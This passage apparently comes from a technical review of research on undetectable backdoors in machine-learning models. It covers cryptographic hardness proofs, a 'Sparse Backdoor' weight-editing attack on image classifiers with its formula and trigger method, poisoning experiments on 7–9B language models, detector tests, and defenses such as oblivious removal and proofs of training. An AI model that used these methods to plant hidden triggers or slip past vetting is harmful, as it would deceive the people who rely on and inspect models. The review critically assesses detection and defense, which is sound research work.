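Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give white-box proofs for only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random, untrained weights. One applies a cosine in that layer and the other a ReLU. The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that hides the key, and otherwise follows the honest procedure exactly. For the cosine network, detecting the difference is at least as hard as solving problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU network, it is as hard as a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Neither network resembles the deep, fully trained models that people download, and the researchers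 call the result a "proof-of-concept".

### Why poisoned labels can't provide this protection

How a backdoor enters a model limits how well an attacker can hide it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the rule V that decides whether an input contains a trigger. In ordinary poisoned training, the model learns V from labelled examples. The finished model shows the backdoor behaviour only on inputs that contain a trigger, so it also works as a classifier for V. A defender with as many labelled examples could therefore run the same training procedure and recover the rule. If V is too hard for the defender to learn from those examples, the attacker's training fails too.

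Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One trigger rule depended on the number in a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers using a secret random key, both sides scored about 50%, which is chance.

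This doesn't help someone vetting a model before use, because they have no triggered examples to learn from. It also concerns recovering the trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor. But it shows that an attacker who wants cryptographic protection must get it another way, such as through the training randomness or the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 attack by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights.

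*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a related result for an attacker who can choose the model's function directly. The defender must recognise triggered inputs while the model is in use. With limited computing power, this is easier than learning the function from scratch, but it becomes impossible if the functions are complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

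### How Sparse Backdoor edits a trained network

Sparse Backdoor, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* introduced in May 2026, extends white-box undetectability to trained image classifiers. It treats a classifier as an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by one or more fully connected layers that turn the list into class scores. The attack leaves the encoder unchanged and edits some neurons in the later layers. If neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, the edited weights are

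w̃ⱼ = wⱼ + ηⱼ + ξⱼs

Here ηⱼ is random noise and ξⱼ is a random number. The vector s, which the attacker keeps secret, has length 1 and only a few non-zero entries. The attack is named after this "sparse direction."

The attacker also optimises a faint trigger, which changes each colour value by at most 24 out of 255, so that the encoder's output moves along s. Moving the output by a distance β changes the score for class j by about βξⱼ, so the attacker gives the target class the largest ξⱼ. With β = 5, a coefficient of 0.8 adds 4 points to the target's score, while a coefficient of 0.3 adds 1.5 to a competitor's. In a network with several fully connected layers, each layer passes the signal to a new secret direction in the next layer.

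The noise ηⱼ contributes nothing to the backdoor. The attacker adds it because it makes the proof possible.

### The detection game and the sparse PCA problem

The proof describes detection as a game. A challenger flips a coin and gives the detector either a clean model or a backdoored one. The detector may read all the weights and knows how the attack works, but it doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the random numbers the attacker used. It then guesses which model it received. Its advantage is

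|2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1|

A detector's advantage is 0 if it guesses at random, 0.5 if it is right 75% of the time and 1 if it is always right. The attack counts as undetectable if every efficient detector's advantage shrinks towards 0 as the layers get wider.

Winning the game requires solving the sparse PCA problem. A detector receives t lists of d numbers each and has to decide between two explanations:

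- Pure noise: every number comes independently from a bell curve with variance 1.
- Noise with a hidden direction: the lists also vary along a secret direction v, which has only k non-zero entries. The variance along v is 1 + θ instead of 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 lists of 10,000 numbers, v has 100 non-zero entries, and θ is 2. Someone who knew v could measure the variance along it and easily tell whether it is 3 or 1. Without v, the signal is very hard to see, because it raises the variance of each affected number by only about 2%, less than the measurement error from 1,000 lists. Looking for the direction with the largest variance doesn't help either, because pure noise of this size has directions in which the measured variance reaches about 17 by chance. A detector with unlimited time could try every set of 100 positions, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ of them.

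The hardness assumption applies when k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than

k√(log d / t)

The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which is to detect a hidden group of people who are all friends with one another in a random social network where every other pair has a 50% chance of being friends. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the network, nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. Researchers have shown that an efficient solution to sparse PCA in the hard range would also solve this problem. Most experts believe that no such solution exists, but nobody has proved it.

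### Why a detector must also flag a harmless copy

Nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained models, so the proof uses a substitute for the clean side of the game. It takes the original model and adds the noise ηⱼ without the backdoor term ξⱼs. The argument then has three steps:

1. The noise is too weak to change the model's answers. If the highest class score is 8 and the next is 5, noise that moves each score by less than 1.5 can't change the winner.
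2. A model that gives the same answers as a clean one, with or without a trigger, has no backdoor. The noisy copy is therefore harmless.
3. Telling the noisy copy from the backdoored model is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

The last step turns any successful detector into a solution to sparse PCA. Take the lists yⱼ from a sparse PCA problem, scale them by the noise level τ and add them to the original weights:

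ŵⱼ = wⱼ + τyⱼ

The result is a noisy copy if the lists are pure noise, and a backdoored model if they contain a hidden direction, with θ equal to the variance of ξⱼ divided by τ². A detector that could tell the two models apart would therefore solve the sparse PCA problem. Knowing the original weights doesn't help, because subtracting them leaves the same problem.

A detector that catches 90% of the backdoored models would thus have to flag about 90% of the harmless copies too. These false alarms may be rare in practice, because honest suppliers don't normally add random noise to a few neurons before publishing a model, so a detector that recognised the noise could catch the attack without rejecting many published models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues that a harmless model should pass inspection wherever it came from. That is a reasonable definition, but someone choosing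 among real models cares more about false alarms on those models. The proofs of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues are stronger here, because they compare the backdoored model with one from the honest training procedure.

### Results on nine combinations of network and dataset

The table gives averages over ten runs for each combination of three networks and three datasets. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on about 390 to 730 clean images.

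| Data and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Over 99% |
| House numbers, small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
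| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Sparse Backdoor works less well than DFBA, which always succeeded and lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points. It lowered the accuracy of the two convolutional networks by 6 to 9 points, which a vetter who knew the original's accuracy would probably notice. The vision transformer lost at most 1.4 points. The attack's success rate on traffic signs also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points, although an attacker could discard the bad runs.

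The edited weights don't account for all of the attack's success. The trigger sent 28.6% of images to the target class in the clean convolutional network for house numbers, and 18.6% in the clean vision transformer for CIFAR-10. This rate was below 3% in six of the nine combinations.

Fine-tuning did not protect models consistently. It nearly removed the backdoor from ResNet-18 on house numbers but had almost no effect on the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Again, recovered accuracy did not mean the backdoor was gone. On CIFAR-10, one epoch of fine-tuning raised the small convolutional network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

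### What the detector tests show

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* also tests three trigger-inversion methods, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies for each combination. It measures a detector's advantage as the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of noisy copies it flagged. The average advantage was 0.12, which the paper describes as close to random guessing, which would score 0.

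With groups this small, random guessing would score above 0 on average, because the score is an absolute difference and chance differences in either direction raise it. A detector that flagged each model with 50% probability would average about 0.18, so the result of 0.12 is no evidence of detection. But ten models per group is also too few to rule out a moderately useful detector.

Adding up the nine combinations gives a clearer comparison:

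| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noisy copies flagged | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE show no sign of detecting the backdoor. FeatureRE brought the overall average down because it classified nearly every model in a combination the same way. UNICORN flagged almost twice as many backdoored models as copies. A difference that large would occur by chance roughly 4% of the time. That isn't strong evidence when three detectors were tested, but it would justify a larger test.

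### How the tested models differ from the proof

The proof applies in the limit as layers grow wider, so it does not bound a detector's advantage for a layer of a particular size, such as ResNet-18's final layer, which has 512 inputs. Even in theory, its guarantee is weaker than that of good encryption, because known algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than brute force.

The hidden signal in the tested models is also much stronger than the hardness condition suggests. In ResNet-18, k is 22 and the attack changes ten neurons, so k√(log d / t) is about 17. The reported values of θ range from about 9,200 to 25,600. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* argues that these values are compatible with the condition because θ/k doesn't grow systematically with layer size. But a condition about growth is of little use for judging three networks of fixed size, and sparse PCA becomes easy when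 the signal is strong enough.

This matters most to a vetter with a trusted reference checkpoint. Subtracting it from the suspect model's weights always reveals that someone changed the final layer. Under the proof's conditions, the vetter couldn't tell whether the difference was harmless noise or noise with a backdoor, but at the reported signal strengths they probably could. In ResNet-18, about 95–98% of the squared size of the difference would lie along one direction, compared with about 13% for pure noise in ten neurons. A singular value decomposition, which researchers also use to read language-model diffs, should find this direction. These percentages are calculations from the paper's settings, not experimental results.

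The secret direction may also be easier to guess than the proof assumes. In all the experiments, the attacker chose it by optimising a trigger against the encoder, which the vetter also has. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that different random starts lead to different directions, but a vetter could repeat the optimisation many times and test each resulting direction against the weights.

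Finally, the noisy copies weren't exactly equivalent to the originals, agreeing with them on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the combination. The trigger worked about equally often on both, so the noise doesn't seem to have created a backdoor. The small disagreement is therefore a less serious problem than the strength of the signal.

The mathematical argument shows that reading every weight doesn't guarantee detection. But the experiments don't rule out that an efficient check could detect the nine tested combinations, especially if it uses a reference.

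### The comparison with malicious software

Hong and colleagues doubt that a universal backdoor detector is possible, but they argue by analogy with compiled programs rather than from a cryptographic proof. Antivirus tools can recognise known malicious code, and other tools can remove code that never runs, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor. Neural networks, like programs, can compute almost any function, so Hong and colleagues expect the same limit to apply.

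Researchers have developed provable defenses against adversarial examples, but in that setting an attacker may be able to change only 1,024 pixels by 3% each. Someone who edits a model can change millions or billions of weights by any amount. Checking whether a network has a given property is also NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

The comparison explains why a universal detector is unlikely, but it doesn't make every implant hard to find. For example, deleting neurons that never activate, much as one would delete code that never runs, destroys the standard DFBA backdoor. Hong and colleagues believe that for any single backdoored network, some defense can detect the backdoor, but the vetter doesn't know which defense to use.

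### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs. The method builds on a technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67. The user then asks for 45 + 67, which gives 12. An attacker who sabotaged 7 + 5 gains nothing, because the user never asks the program for that sum. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

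A similar method works for a model that predicts a quantity, if the true relationship is close to linear. The defender runs the model on two random points on a straight line through the input of interest, rather than on the input itself. If the model predicts 3 at a distance of 2 from the input and 5 at a distance of 4 in the same direction, extrapolating gives a prediction of 1 for the input. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the predictions. The points are far enough from the input, and random enough, that a backdoor affecting few inputs rarely changes the result.

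This basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on how many values each input has. However, small errors in the model's predictions can grow in proportion to the number of input values. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove results for polynomial relationships and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method for yes-or-no functions produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time.

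The method assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor. It requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled samples. It also requires the true relationship between inputs and outputs to belong to one of several suitable classes, which the defender usually has to assume. Nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs or writing text fits any of these classes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

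Randomised smoothing sounds similar but is less secure. It adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can neutralise triggers that change an input much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or make the model give the wrong answer for every input near the target input.

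### Proving how a model was trained

Hong and colleagues suggest asking the supplier for proof of how they made the model. One possible tool is a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The customer would specify the training procedure, and the supplier would prove that running it produced the delivered weights. Any later edit would make the weights inconsistent with the proof.

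The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues plant their white-box backdoors by following the training procedure exactly and tampering only with its randomness. The customer could supply the random numbers, the supplier could prove that they came from a fair source, or several independent servers could generate them together.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than training the model. Hong and colleagues also mention "proof-of-learning", which checks whether a model is plausibly the result of training. This check has to allow for small differences in how hardware carries out calculations, which can make two honest runs produce different weights. In 2022, Hong and colleagues considered verification possible in principle but not yet efficient. Verification also requires the customer to know what correct training looks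 like, so it suits a customer who only rents computing power better than one who relies on the supplier's expertise.

A valid proof would rule out an implanted trojan but not a backdoor from poisoned training. If the approved dataset contained poisoned examples, a model trained honestly on it would learn the backdoor, and the proof would still be valid. But the attacker could no longer set weights directly. Under Kaneko's result, a backdoor learned only from poisoned labels can't have cryptographic protection against a defender with enough triggered examples. The result doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, so some risk would remain.
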